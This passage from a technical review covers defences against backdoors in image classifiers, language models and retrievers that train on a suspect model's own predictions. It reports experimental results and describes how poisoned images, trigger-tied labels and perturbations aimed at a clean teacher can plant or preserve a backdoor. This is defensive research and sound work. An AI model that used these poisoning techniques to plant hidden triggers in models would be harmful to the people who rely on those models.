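In most comparisons so far, the defender had images from the same benchmark as the suspect model's training data. Someone who has only a downloaded model may not have such images, but can easily collect out-of-distribution ones, meaning images from a different source than the training data. Pang and colleagues found that their label-free method often works on these images, though some backdoors survive. There is much less evidence for language and retrieval models, and it does not show whether a suspect model's own answers to trigger-free inputs are enough to remove a backdoor.

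### Labelling an image that has no correct class

A speed-limit sign belongs to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, but a CIFAR-10 model still has to divide its probability among them. It might assign 0.36 to "automobile", 0.34 to "truck" and 0.30 to the other eight combined. The hard pseudo-label is then "automobile", which an annotator could not mark as right or wrong. The hard label is also unstable, because a slightly darker photograph of the same sign might get 0.34 for "automobile" and 0.36 for "truck". That would change the hard label to "truck" even though the soft label would barely change.

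The earlier estimate of $n(1-\text{ACC})$ wrong labels is meaningless for such images. But hard labels train the student to be far more confident than the suspect model. If the student's probabilities match the suspect model's, the cross-entropy derivative is 0.36 − 1 = −0.64 for "automobile" and +0.34 for "truck". Training therefore widens the gap between the two probabilities, although they are nearly equal in the suspect model. With soft labels, every derivative is zero once the probabilities match.

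Soft labels still work on unfamiliar images because they describe how the suspect model responds, whatever the image shows. The student has to reproduce those responses, and with ten classes each image provides nine independent numbers to match. However, matching the suspect model on traffic signs does not guarantee a match on frogs, because the two kinds of image may not activate the same internal features. Traffic signs have no fur or feathers, for example, so they may not activate some of the features the model uses to recognise animals.

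### Repairing a model with unfamiliar images

Pang and colleagues also repaired their backdoored CIFAR-10 models with three other sets of images, again using soft labels and a partly randomised student. One set had 2,500 traffic signs from GTSRB, and another had 2,500 photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet pictures. They built the third, Tiny-ImageNet++, from 20,000 images spread evenly over 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the remaining ASR for each attack, with the mean ACC in the last row.

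| Attack | CIFAR-10 images | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3.00% | 11.30% | 4.47% | 3.03% |
| Blended | 4.90% | 6.68% | 61.75% | 11.87% |
| IAB | 1.96% | 1.62% | 1.52% | 1.52% |
| LC | 1.81% | 3.49% | 1.95% | 1.46% |
| SIG | 0.91% | 0.98% | 14.58% | 17.79% |
| WaNet | 9.86% | 83.89% | 7.62% | 22.60% |
| Mean ASR | 3.74% | 17.99% | 15.32% | 9.71% |
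| Mean ACC | 91.59% | 82.59% | 91.06% | 91.99% |

Using Tiny-ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 images reduced accuracy by only about half a percentage point, while using traffic signs reduced it by nine. ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so some of its photographs show something from a CIFAR-10 class, and many others share features with one. The larger set gave slightly better accuracy than the CIFAR-10 images, but it had eight times as many images, so if training again lasted 100 passes, the student also received about eight times as many updates.

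With each of the smaller sets, the defence failed badly against one attack, which the mean ASR obscures. With traffic signs, the ASR was 83.89% for WaNet, which slightly warps the image, but averaged 4.8% over the other five attacks, close to the result for CIFAR-10 images. With Tiny-ImageNet, it was 61.75% for Blended and averaged 6.0% over the other five. A defender who knew the attack could choose images to suit it, but defenders usually don't know which attack was used.

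Pang and colleagues suggest that the simple circles and triangles on traffic signs may set off the warping backdoor. They also suggest that some ImageNet pictures, which come from the internet, contain light noise similar to the faint triggers of Blended, SIG and WaNet. If they are right, an image without a trigger can still activate part of the backdoor. The suspect model's soft labels would then include some of that response, and the student would copy it. Pang and colleagues did not test either explanation directly.

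When Pang and colleagues increased a sample from 500 to 5,000 images, the ASR fell in most cases. But with both ImageNet sets it rose for Blended, SIG and WaNet, which fits the explanation about noise. They also kept the total at 2,000 images and changed only the number of classes the images came from. Accuracy stayed about the same, while the ASR tended to fall as the number of classes increased. A defender is therefore probably better off collecting varied images than many of the same kind. However, even with the largest and most varied set, the ASR was still 17.79% for SIG and 22.60% for WaNet.

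Pang and colleagues also compared soft and hard labels on Tiny-ImageNet. Soft labels gave a mean ACC of 91.06% and hard labels 88.77%, a gap about twice as large as with CIFAR-10 images. The mean ASRs were 15.32% for soft labels and 16.53% for hard labels. Hard labels did better against WaNet, as they had on CIFAR-10 images, but worse against Blended, where the ASR reached 69.48%.

It is more surprising that hard labels worked as well as they did, since many of the images had no correct class. The suspect model gives the same image the same label every time, so even if the label doesn't describe the image, it shows which side of the model's class boundaries the image falls on. The student also started with about 80% of the suspect model's weights, so it did not have to learn those boundaries from scratch.

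### Correct labels on unfamiliar images

An unfamiliar image can cause trouble even when it has a correct class and the defender knows it. Wei and colleagues tested this by giving their seven defences correctly labelled sets of the same size from different sources. For CIFAR-10 they compared:

- images that the suspect model had trained on, with all the poisoned ones removed
- images held back from the same training set
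- images with altered brightness
- synthetic images from generative models
- external photographs, which they selected from ImageNet and shrank to CIFAR-10's size.

Images from the model's own training data preserved accuracy best in every defence, but sometimes failed to remove the backdoor. One clear example was fine-tuning against the Blended attack, where unseen images worked better. This supports the earlier suggestion that fine-tuning on true labels works better when the images are new to the model. Wei and colleagues attribute the improvement to unseen data pushing the weights further from their backdoored starting values. However, when familiar images already worked well against an attack, unseen images sometimes raised the ASR.

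The next table shows three of the defences against the patch attack on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the ASR, then the ACC. The adversarial fine-tuning method is from Zhu, Wei and colleagues, and the last column shows the effect of a correction that Wei and colleagues propose.

| Defence | Held-back images | External images | External images after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.90% / 88.72% | 1.67% / 76.42% | 1.14% / 85.06% |
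| Adversarial fine-tuning | 1.22% / 90.20% | 0.80% / 79.66% | 1.31% / 86.99% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.28% / 89.03% | 0.00% / 82.74% | 0.01% / 86.48% |

Fine-tuning on external images gave an accuracy 12.3 points lower than fine-tuning on the held-back ones. The labels were correct in both cases, so wrong labels cannot explain the loss. Pruning lost about half as much, probably because it changes less of the model. The loss can be much larger on harder tasks. When Wei and colleagues used synthetic images to repair models trained on Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial fine-tuning left a model poisoned by a patch attack with an ACC of only 15.39%.

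In Pang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, which used no true labels, switching to Tiny-ImageNet lowered accuracy by about half a point. The two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different networks, images and training settings. But one plausible reason for the difference is that a suspect model will misclassify many photographs from a new source, and true labels then produce large gradients that fit the model to those photographs. Soft pseudo-labels only train the model to reproduce predictions it already made. On unfamiliar images, true labels could therefore reduce accuracy more than pseudo-labels, the opposite of what one would expect on familiar images. Testing this would require using both kinds of label on the same external set, and Wei and colleagues used given labels throughout.

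### Changing the image to fit the label

Wei and colleagues' correction, Guided Input Calibration, changes the images before the defence uses them. For each image $x_i$ with a given label $y_i$, it looks for a small change $\epsilon_i$ that makes the suspect model agree with the label:

$$\min_{\|\epsilon_i\|_\infty \le 0.1} \; \ell\big(f(x_i + \epsilon_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The constraint allows each pixel value to change by at most 0.1. The search starts from no change and takes 100 steps, while the model's weights stay fixed. The defender then runs an ordinary purification method on the changed images and the given labels. With fine-tuning on external images, this raised ACC from 76.42% to 85.06%.

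The idea is that the model is most confident on its training images, so an image that gets equally high confidence should resemble them internally. Wei and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of an image, $M$ their largest possible length, $W$ the weights of the final layer, and $p$ the model's confidence. If a calibrated image and a training image $x'$ have the same confidence, then

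$$\|\phi(x+\epsilon) - \phi(x')\|^2 \;\le\; 4M^2 - \frac{4}{\|W\|^2}\left(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2$$

At $p = 0.5$ the logarithm is zero, so the bound allows any two sets of features. The bound becomes useful only when the model is very confident.

The training images in this argument include the attacker's, and a backdoored model is also very confident that frogs with the patch are "bird". Calibrating a photograph labelled "bird" could in principle make it resemble a triggered image. The limit on $\epsilon$ makes this less likely, and Wei and colleagues report that the calibrated images showed no signs of poisoning. The ASR rose slightly in some tests, such as from 10.07% to 10.47% for adversarial fine-tuning against Blended. They attribute such increases to calibration, which brings the images closer to the training data and so weakens the push away from the starting weights.

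Calibration also provides indirect evidence about pseudo-labels. When it succeeds, the suspect model predicts the given label for the changed image, so fine-tuning on that label is the same as fine-tuning on a hard pseudo-label. Fine-tuning on the calibrated external images reduced the patch backdoor's ASR to 1.14%, even though the student started with all of the suspect model's weights. This suggests that labels the model already predicts can sometimes be enough to remove a simple backdoor. But calibration may have failed on some images, and the small pixel changes may also have helped.

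A defender without labels could not get the same benefit by calibrating each image to the model's own prediction. If the model mistakes a frog for a deer, calibration would change the image to make the model more certain that it shows a deer.

### Language models

A language model predicts text by repeatedly choosing among thousands of words or parts of words. Most prompts have many acceptable answers, so the distinction between correct and wrong labels is less clear than in image classification. A defender can easily collect the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts, but training on them has the same problem as training on soft pseudo-labels.

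Suppose the defender samples each word $k$ from the model's own probabilities $p$. The average derivative for the score of any word $j$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{k \sim p}\big[\,p(j) - \mathbf{1}[k=j]\,\big] = p(j) - p(j) = 0$$

Training an exact copy of the suspect model on its own sampled answers therefore gives a gradient of zero on average. With a limited number of answers, random variation in the sample still moves the weights a little, but there is no reason for it to move them away from the backdoor. If the defender always takes the most probable word, the answers are hard labels, and the gradients are small wherever the model is confident.

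Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by finding the trigger and putting it in the student's prompt, so that the student's answers differ from the teacher's and it has something to learn. They also train the student on ordinary prompts to keep its other answers from changing. This seems to work well. Another language model rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, and the mean score fell from 3.57 to 3.56. The largest drop in any group of tests was from 3.76 to 3.38.

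*Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) applies the same idea to models that generate images from text. It trains the backdoored model to produce the same output for a prompt with the trigger as for the same prompt without it. The targets again come from the backdoored model itself, and the defender again needs the trigger to build the training prompts.

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, come closer to testing trigger-free answers alone. They distilled a backdoored language model into a student without a backdoor. The student wrote the answers, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next word. When 2% of the prompts contained the trigger, a three-billion-parameter student picked up the backdoor, with an ASR of 89.2%.

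As a defence, Fu and colleagues replaced possible trigger words with synonyms and computed the teacher's probabilities on the reworded prompt, while the student still received the original. In the strictest version, they used the reworded prompt's probabilities wherever these differed at all from the original prompt's. This reduced the ASR to 6.67%. The student behaved in the same harmful way on 4.17% of prompts without the trigger, so the trigger made little difference. However, the student scored 53.22% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 59.84% for a milder version that left an ASR of 15.00%.

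This suggests that a backdoored language model can be used to train a student model without passing on much of the backdoor, at least when the attacker has not designed the backdoor to spread through ordinary outputs. But the student started without a backdoor, so the experiment cannot show that training on the same answers would remove one. A defender who already had a clean model of the same size could use that model instead.

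A direct test would disturb the weights of a backdoored language model without using the trigger, then train the model on its own answers to trigger-free prompts. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues did this in their main experiments, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. There is even less evidence for speech. Fu and colleagues tested only text, and none of the other experiments used speech, so they don't show whether pseudo-labels would help repair a speech recogniser.

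### Retrieval models

A retriever is a model that finds the documents most relevant to a question, which a language model can then use to write an answer. Its training data pairs questions with correct documents. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) tested whether such data could remove a backdoor that makes a retriever return unhelpful passages when the question contains the word "author".

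They scored the final answers with F1, which compares the words in each answer with those in the correct one. A working backdoor therefore gives a low score on triggered questions, and a successful repair should raise it. The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

| Retriever | F1 on ordinary questions | F1 on triggered questions |
|---|---|---|
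| Backdoored | 53.99% | 25.62% |
| After fine-tuning on correct pairs | 55.51% | 25.46% |
| After pruning 30% of the weights and fine-tuning | 54.16% | 25.52% |

Fine-tuning used 27,500 correct examples, eleven times as many as Pang and colleagues gave each defence in their main comparison. It slightly improved the ordinary answers but left the backdoor as strong as before. Training for up to 30 passes did not reliably help, and the results on a second set of questions were similar.

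Xu and colleagues also tried planting a second backdoor and removing it, hoping this would remove the original one too. In one version, the second backdoor worked on every example they checked, and training against it stopped it completely, but the original backdoor survived.

Even if a retriever's pseudo-labels were all correct, fine-tuning on them would not remove this backdoor, because it survives fine-tuning on the true labels. The attackers had also trained the retriever on 27,500 clean examples. If the defence used the same examples, fine-tuning would have changed the retriever little because it already fitted them, much as happened with the image models that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on familiar data. Fine-tuning on new questions might work better.

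A retriever can produce its own labels by ranking documents. The hard pseudo-label for a question would be the highest-scoring document. For a soft one, the defender could turn the scores of several candidate documents into probabilities, as with a classifier's raw scores. Xu and colleagues used correct documents in their purification tests, so those tests do not show how well a retriever's own rankings would work. Their results suggest that a defender using those rankings would also need to disturb the model more than fine-tuning or pruning does, for example by replacing some of the weights with random values.

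## What happens if some of the inputs carry the trigger?

Triggered images in the defence set can do far more damage than ordinary label errors, because the suspect model pseudo-labels them as the attacker's target class, which reinforces the link between the trigger and that class. Anyone who collects photographs from an untrusted source or reuses part of a poisoned training set could end up with such images. Some defences use model predictions safely on such data, but they need a way to keep the target class out of the labels.

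### How the pseudo-labels teach the backdoor again

Suppose 25 of the 2,500 images in a CIFAR-10 defence set carry the patch, and none of the 25 shows a bird. With an ASR of 97%, the suspect model labels about 24 of them "bird". At the error rate used earlier, it also mislabels about 179 of the 2,475 trigger-free images. The 24 are only about an eighth of the wrong labels, but they all pair the patch with "bird", and only one patched image has a different label.

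At first these labels barely affect training, because they match what the model already predicts. If the model gives a triggered image of a frog a probability of 0.97 for "bird", the cross-entropy derivative for that class is −0.03. If the defence then lowers the probability to 0.10, the derivative becomes −0.90, and training pushes the "bird" score back up. These images therefore counteract the defence more strongly as the backdoor weakens. Replacing some weights with random values, as Pang and colleagues do, would not prevent this, because the student would still have to match a teacher that predicts "bird" for images with the patch.

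Soft labels have the same problem. Suppose the suspect model gives the triggered frog a probability of 0.97 for "bird", 0.02 for "frog", 0.005 for "deer" and a total of 0.005 for the other seven classes. A temperature of 4 changes the probabilities for "bird" and "frog" to about 0.36 and 0.14, so the student learns more about frogs, but "bird" is still the most probable class.

True labels have the opposite effect. An annotator would label the same image "frog", which gives a derivative of +0.97 for "bird" and strongly lowers its score. The 25 triggered images would therefore help remove the backdoor. A bird with the patch is an exception, since its correct label also pairs the patch with the target class. A defender can tolerate some triggered images if an annotator labels them, but not if the suspect model does.

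### How much contamination can a defence tolerate?

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when poisoned examples get into the clean set that a defence needs in *META-SIFT*. They tested five methods. Two purify a model, and the other three detect poisoned images, detect backdoored models, or train a model despite wrong labels.

| Method | Result with a clean set | Result with a contaminated set |
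|---|---|---|
| I-BAU (purification) | ASR 12.58% | ASR 81.82% with 8 poisoned images in 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse (purification) | ASR 18.83% | ASR 62.67% with 30 in 1,000 |
| Frequency detector (finds poisoned images) | Finds 99.95% | Finds 3.11% with 1 in 100 |
| MNTD (finds backdoored models) | AUC 99.92% | AUC 62.78% with 10 in 1,000 |
| MW-Net (trains despite wrong labels) | Accuracy 91.18% | Accuracy 81.84% with 20 mislabelled images in 100 |

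AUC measures how well a detector separates two groups, with 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. The two purification methods worked on a traffic-sign model with a patch backdoor that had an ASR of 97.4% before any defence.

The poisoned images in the purification tests had the attacker's labels, not the suspect model's. But a model with an ASR of 97.4% would also give nearly all of them the attacker's labels, so the results should apply almost directly to pseudo-labels. I-BAU lost most of its effect when 0.8% of the set was poisoned, and the 24 images in the example above make up 0.96% of its set.

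The last row of the table, by contrast, involves only ordinary label errors. With a fifth of the clean set mislabelled, MW-Net lost about nine points of accuracy but still did much better than training without a defence, which gave 69.99%. The comparison is loose because the methods and datasets differ, but it fits the earlier argument that scattered mistakes do less harm than a few consistent ones.

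Neural Cleanse tolerated more contamination than I-BAU. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is because I-BAU adds its reconstructed trigger to fewer images, which the poisoned images outweigh more easily. When they drew the set at random from the poisoned training data, I-BAU left the patch backdoor with an ASR of 96.55%, almost the same as with no defence. None of the five methods distils a suspect model, so the exact tolerance of Pang and colleagues' defence is unknown.

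### Finding the triggered images first

People who check the images by hand as a precaution can miss most of the poisoned ones. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. When the attack had changed both image and label, the inspectors missed 10.8% of the poisoned examples on average. When it had changed only the image, they missed more than 86%, hardly better than the 90% that random guessing would miss. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean examples as poisoned.

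These results are a problem for a defender who wants to avoid labelling. Someone who checks each image against its pseudo-label would probably notice most of the frogs labelled "bird" and miss about 3 of the 24, but they would have to recognise the object in every photograph, which is most of the work of labelling it. Someone who looks only for odd patterns might miss about 21, although a black-and-white patch should be easier to notice than the faint changes used in many attacks.

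Meta-Sift, the filter that Zeng and colleagues propose, uses the mismatch between poisoned examples and the rest of the data. It looks for a subset $B$ such that a model trained on $B$ does as badly as possible on everything outside it:

$$\max_B \sum_{(x,y)\notin B} \ell\big(f_{\theta(B)}(x),\,y\big)$$

Here $\theta(B)$ stands for the parameters that result from training on $B$. The subset $B$ must contain the same number of examples from each class and at least half of the data. If $B$ is clean, it contains no patched frogs labelled "bird", so the model trained on it has a high loss on such examples.

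Because trying every subset is impossible, Meta-Sift uses a small network that gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 based on its loss, and adjusts that network during one pass through the data. It repeats this several times, applies the results to randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images, and averages the weights. The defender keeps the examples with the highest weights in each class.

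On CIFAR-10, this took five runs of about 100 seconds each and selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, in all twelve attacks tested. With a set chosen this way, I-BAU reduced the ASR of the patch backdoor on traffic signs to 10.65%, slightly lower than with randomly chosen clean images. The method becomes less precise as the defender selects more images, and it assumes that most of each class is clean.

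Meta-Sift also needs labels, which in these tests came with the poisoned training set. A defender with unlabelled photographs would have to use the suspect model's predictions as labels. This might work, because a picture of a frog that carries the trigger and is labelled "bird" would still fit badly with the other examples. The filter might also remove some images that the model misclassified without a trigger. However, Zeng and colleagues ran Meta-Sift on training sets of at least 12,000 images, and a model trained on only 2,500 may be too inaccurate to tell poisoned images from difficult ones.

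### Subtracting the poisoned model's answer

Some defenders have the whole poisoned training set and control training. They usually want to keep the suspicious images, because many are harmless and even the triggered ones show real frogs and horses. So they discard those images' labels and have a model predict new ones.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, use two networks. They deliberately train the Victim to learn the backdoor, while the Beneficiary is the model the defender wants to keep. The method needs no clean examples.

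It relies on the fact that a network learns a trigger faster than it learns ordinary classes. Early in training, the network is already confident about triggered images but still unsure about most others. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

$$e(x) = -\sum_k p(k \mid x)\,\log p(k \mid x)$$

If the Victim gives a triggered frog image a probability of 0.99 for "bird" and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, the entropy of its prediction is about 0.08. If it gives an ordinary frog image 0.4 for "frog" and 0.3 each for "deer" and "cat", the entropy is about 1.09.

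The procedure has three stages:

1. The Victim trains on the whole dataset for one pass. The method then rescales the entropies to run from 0 to 1 and treats images below a threshold as suspicious. From then on the Victim trains only on these, with their given labels, which strengthens its backdoor. On CIFAR-10 this stage takes three passes, while the threshold falls to 0.2.
2. The Beneficiary trains for 100 passes on the remaining images with their given labels. A technique called AttentionMix blends the part of each image that most affects the prediction with the same part of another image. This tends to damage any trigger that the filter missed.
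3. The Beneficiary predicts labels for the suspicious images and trains for another 100 passes on both groups.

In the last stage the Beneficiary may still have some of the backdoor and label a triggered frog "bird". The method therefore subtracts the Victim's probabilities from each pseudo-label:

$$y' = \text{clip}\big(\hat{y}_{\text{Beneficiary}} - p_{\text{Victim}},\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The pseudo-label $\hat{y}$ is a list with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, and "clip" replaces negative values with 0. If the Beneficiary predicts "bird" and the Victim gives "bird" a probability of 0.98, the label for "bird" falls from 1 to 0.02, and the image has almost no effect on training. If the Beneficiary predicts "frog" and the Victim gives "frog" a probability of 0.01, the label for "frog" falls only to 0.99. The Victim predicts the wrong class for most ordinary images, so the subtraction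 lowers the label for their correct class only slightly.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues added the steps one at a time on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned. The first five result columns give the ASR, and the last gives the mean ACC, calculated from their results.

| Steps used | Patch | Blended | WaNet | IAB | LC | Mean ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 99.76% | 95.84% | 95.18% | 96.93% | 94.6% |
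| Filtering | 10.01% | 76.70% | 90.97% | 93.04% | 2.70% | 93.5% |
| + AttentionMix | 0.42% | 1.42% | 25.16% | 50.01% | 2.09% | 92.5% |
| + pseudo-labels | 1.21% | 1.52% | 1.23% | 28.79% | 3.29% | 94.1% |
| + subtraction for suspicious images | 1.00% | 0.73% | 0.61% | 1.43% | 1.06% | 94.1% |
| + subtraction for all images | 0.62% | 0.63% | 0.54% | 1.13% | 1.01% | 94.1% |

Pseudo-labels raised accuracy by about 1.6 points. Even when the Victim's answer was not subtracted, they greatly reduced the ASR for WaNet and IAB, probably because the Beneficiary by then gave many triggered images their true class, which contradicts the backdoor. The ASR rose slightly for the other three attacks, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues attribute to triggered images that the Beneficiary still assigned to the target class. Subtracting the Victim's answer reduced the ASR for IAB from 28.79% to 1.43% without lowering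 accuracy.

A defender who receives a finished model could not easily copy the filtering step, because the network also becomes confident about ordinary images as training continues, and low entropy stops being a sign of the trigger. But the subtraction suggests another use for a suspect model. Its prediction can show which class to avoid when another model supplies the label.

### Leaving out the labelled class

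A poisoned model often retains information about the true class of a triggered image. In *NT-ML*, Huo and Wolter (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 model on data with a patch backdoor. For triggered images, the true class was among the model's two most probable classes more than 80% of the time. A model can therefore assign almost all its probability to "bird" for a patched frog and still rank "frog" second.

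Their defence begins with ordinary training on the poisoned set. The resulting model then makes soft pseudo-labels for every training image, but leaves out the class $y$ in the image's given label and rescales the others to sum to 1:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j \neq y}\exp(z_j)}, \qquad k \neq y$$

The poisoned model gives the triggered frog a probability of 0.97 for "bird", 0.02 for "frog" and 0.005 for "deer". Removing "bird" and rescaling the rest gives about 0.67 for "frog" and 0.17 for "deer", and a second model learns to match these probabilities. The target class can't appear in a triggered image's pseudo-label, because the attacker labelled the image with that class and the method removes the labelled class.

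This removes less of the backdoor than one might expect. The last column below shows the ASR after a further repair that uses correctly labelled clean images. BPP subtly reduces the number of colours in an image, Refool adds a reflection, and Narcissus is a recent clean-label attack.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | After ordinary training | After retraining on the outputs | After repair with clean labelled images |
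|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.89% | 91.17% | 1.84% |
| WaNet | 92.34% | 85.40% | 0.89% |
| BPP | 99.22% | 96.67% | 2.57% |
| LC | 99.97% | 45.89% | 1.92% |
| Refool | 90.69% | 78.82% | 3.62% |
| Narcissus | 86.48% | 71.92% | 8.96% |
| Mean | 94.43% | 78.31% | 3.30% |

Retraining on the outputs reduced the mean ASR by 16.12 points, but much of that came from LC. Without LC, the mean reduction is about 8.5 points. The effect may be limited because $q$ leaves out the labelled class, so the loss has zero derivative with respect to that class's raw score. Training changes the scores of "frog", "deer" and the other classes, but it does not directly lower the score of "bird" on a triggered image, as training against "bird" would.

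Keeping the labelled class in the pseudo-labels seems to be worse than removing it. For the patch attack, Huo and Wolter plotted the models' internal representations of triggered images. Some of these images moved closer to the ordinary images of their true class after retraining without the labelled class, but not after retraining on the full set of probabilities. This indirect evidence is consistent with unaltered soft labels passing on the backdoor.

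The final repair uses a clean labelled set equal to 5% of the training data. The second model learns from the true labels and the first model's probabilities, while the first learns from the true labels and the second's internal features. The mean ASR fell to 3.30%, compared with 13.19% for fine-tuning on a clean set of the same size. Clean accuracy fell from 91.12% to 88.02%. Most of the reduction in ASR came in this step, so the results do not show that a defender can do without true labels.

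### Changing the image until the prediction changes

Another way to find the hidden true class is to disturb the triggered image. An adversarial attack makes tiny changes to an image so that a model misclassifies it. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, applied one to the training images of backdoored models. Starting from the original image, each step moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss for the given label:

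$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x_k),\,y))\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ keeps the total change within a limit. The process stops when the prediction changes.

Triggered images usually needed more steps than ordinary ones. In all six attacks tested, when the prediction changed, it changed to the true class for at least 40% of the triggered images. A random guess among the other nine classes would be right about 11% of the time. Yin and colleagues suspect that these steps stop the trigger from activating the backdoor neurons, so the model must rely on the rest of the picture.

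Their defence, AIBD, uses both observations. It trains a model on the whole poisoned set, perturbs every image until the prediction changes, and records the number of steps and the new class. It then applies a correction that makes ordinary and triggered images easier to tell apart, treats the images that needed the most steps as suspicious, replaces their labels with the new class, and retrains the model. Since the defender doesn't know how many images carry the trigger, AIBD starts with the top 20% and lowers this share by two percentage points at a time until clean accuracy recovers.

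This attack always changes the model's prediction, so a triggered image first classified as "bird" can't be relabelled "bird". Yin and colleagues tested how much the choice of new class matters by comparing three treatments of the suspicious images on CIFAR-10. The figures are means over six attacks.

| Treatment of suspicious images | ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to increase its loss on the given labels | 2.77% | 78.52% |
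| Random labels | 1.26% | 83.24% |
| Class predicted after the adversarial change | 0.33% | 84.99% |

Random labels remove almost all of the backdoor. The adversarial labels remove somewhat more and preserve more accuracy, presumably because many of them are correct. This suggests that a pseudo-label for a triggered image mainly has to avoid the target class, and that matching the true class helps less.

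The detection rates help explain why a few missed images do little harm here. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, AIBD found on average 98.35% of the 5,000 triggered images, or about 4,920, and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the others, or about 610. The roughly 80 triggered images it missed still have the label "bird". Turner and colleagues needed only 75 triggered images to plant a backdoor, but here about 60 times as many triggered images as were missed now have other labels, which counteracts the link between the trigger and "bird".

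The same idea would suit a defender with a finished model and unlabelled photographs, although Yin and colleagues did not test this. The defender could use the suspect model's prediction as the label to move away from, and the number of steps would show which photographs look suspicious. At the rates above, the defender would find nearly all of the 25 triggered images in the earlier example and also flag about 33 of the others. Discarding all the flagged images would probably be safer than relabelling them, because relabelling would give wrong labels to ordinary frogs pushed out of "frog" and to patched birds, which belong to the target class.

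The rates may be worse in practice, since Yin and colleagues measured them on the images the model had trained on. They also found that when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training set, triggered images were harder to separate and the ASR after the defence was higher.

### Cleaning the labeller first

Other defences make sure that the model has little or no backdoor before it labels suspicious images. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao et al., 2023) divides the training set into a clean pool and a polluted pool, and updates both during training. The clean pool starts with ten trusted images per class. The model trains by semi-supervised learning, using the given labels for the clean pool and its own predictions in place of the given labels for all other images. At each update, the images whose given labels best match the model's predictions enter the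 clean pool.

A difficult clean image can have as high a loss as a poisoned one. To tell them apart, Gao and colleagues copy the model and train the copy for one pass on all the images with their given labels. The loss on poisoned images falls quickly because the trigger is easy to learn, while the loss on difficult clean images falls more slowly. The images whose loss falls least are added to the clean pool, and the copy is not used again.

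The pseudo-labels come from a model that has not learned from the polluted pool's labels, so most of the attacker's labels are kept out. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues report a mean attack success rate of 1.1% and an accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 94.2% for an undefended model.

They also tested DBD, an earlier defence. It first learns image features without labels, then trains the final layer on the whole poisoned set, including the attacker's labels. It then removes the labels of suspicious images and lets the model predict new ones. DBD reduced the ASR to below 1% for five of the six attacks on CIFAR-10 but left it at 100% for IAB. Gao and colleagues attribute this failure to the ten passes in which the final layer learned from the poisoned labels. If those passes plant the backdoor, the later pseudo-labels can preserve it.

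Zhang and colleagues avoid this by repairing the model with true labels before it labels anything. At the mean ASR of 4.49% that remained after the repair, the model would label about 1 of the 25 triggered images in the earlier example "bird" and about 24 as other classes, almost exactly the reverse of the original figures. Training on the same images would then work against the backdoor, which may be part of why the ASR fell further when the repaired model trained on its own pseudo-labels. The method's confidence threshold alone would not exclude the target-class labels, because a model with a working backdoor assigns them to triggered images with very high confidence.

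### A clean teacher with poisoned images

In the reverse situation, someone has a trustworthy model but untrusted images. They may want to train a smaller copy of the model, or adapt it to photographs from a new source, using the model's predictions as labels to avoid labelling the new images by hand. An attacker who can add images to this collection cannot choose their labels.

Ordinary triggered images help the attacker little if the teacher is clean. A clean teacher has not learned to associate the patch with "bird", so it should label most patched frogs "frog". The student then learns to ignore the patch, as it would with an annotator's labels. This protection only works if the teacher doesn't assign triggered images to the target class.

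The attacker can get around this defence by putting the patch only on photographs of birds. The teacher correctly labels every patched image "bird", which produces a clean-label attack on the student. Adding the patch alone would probably not be enough, since Turner and colleagues found that this rarely works unless the images are also hard to recognise. But if the attacker distorts the birds too much, a clean teacher may stop labelling them "bird".

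A more direct method is to alter other images until the clean teacher also sees the target class. Zeng and colleagues did something close to this when they tested whether an attacker could evade Meta-Sift. For each poisoned image $x$ with target class $t$, they searched for a change that made a clean model agree with the attacker's label:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \; \ell\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

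The search succeeded without large visible changes. If such images entered an unlabelled collection, a similar clean teacher would tend to label them "bird", and the student would again be trained on images that pair the patch with the target class. The student could then learn a backdoor that its teacher does not have. Zeng and colleagues used the images to test their filter rather than to train a student, and their attacker had access to the entire training set, so their experiment does not show how well the attack would work against an unfamiliar teacher.

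Meta-Sift gave the altered images higher weights than ordinary poisoned ones, but the 1,000 images it chose included none of the altered ones. A defender with a clean teacher could therefore try running the filter on the teacher's pseudo-labels before training the student, as long as most images in each predicted class don't carry the trigger.

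## Can an attacker corrupt the labels, and would the defender notice?

The case for pseudo-labels assumes that a backdoored model behaves normally on trigger-free inputs, but an attacker who trained the suspect model can break this assumption. They can concentrate the model's mistakes in one class, tie the backdoor to something that ordinary images contain, or hide it in the predicted probabilities while keeping the top class correct. Experiments show that labels can carry a backdoor even when nobody has altered the images, though most of these experiments involve training a new student model rather than repairing a suspect one. The defender can check the labels, but the simplest check would miss many of these attacks.

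### Checking a sample by hand
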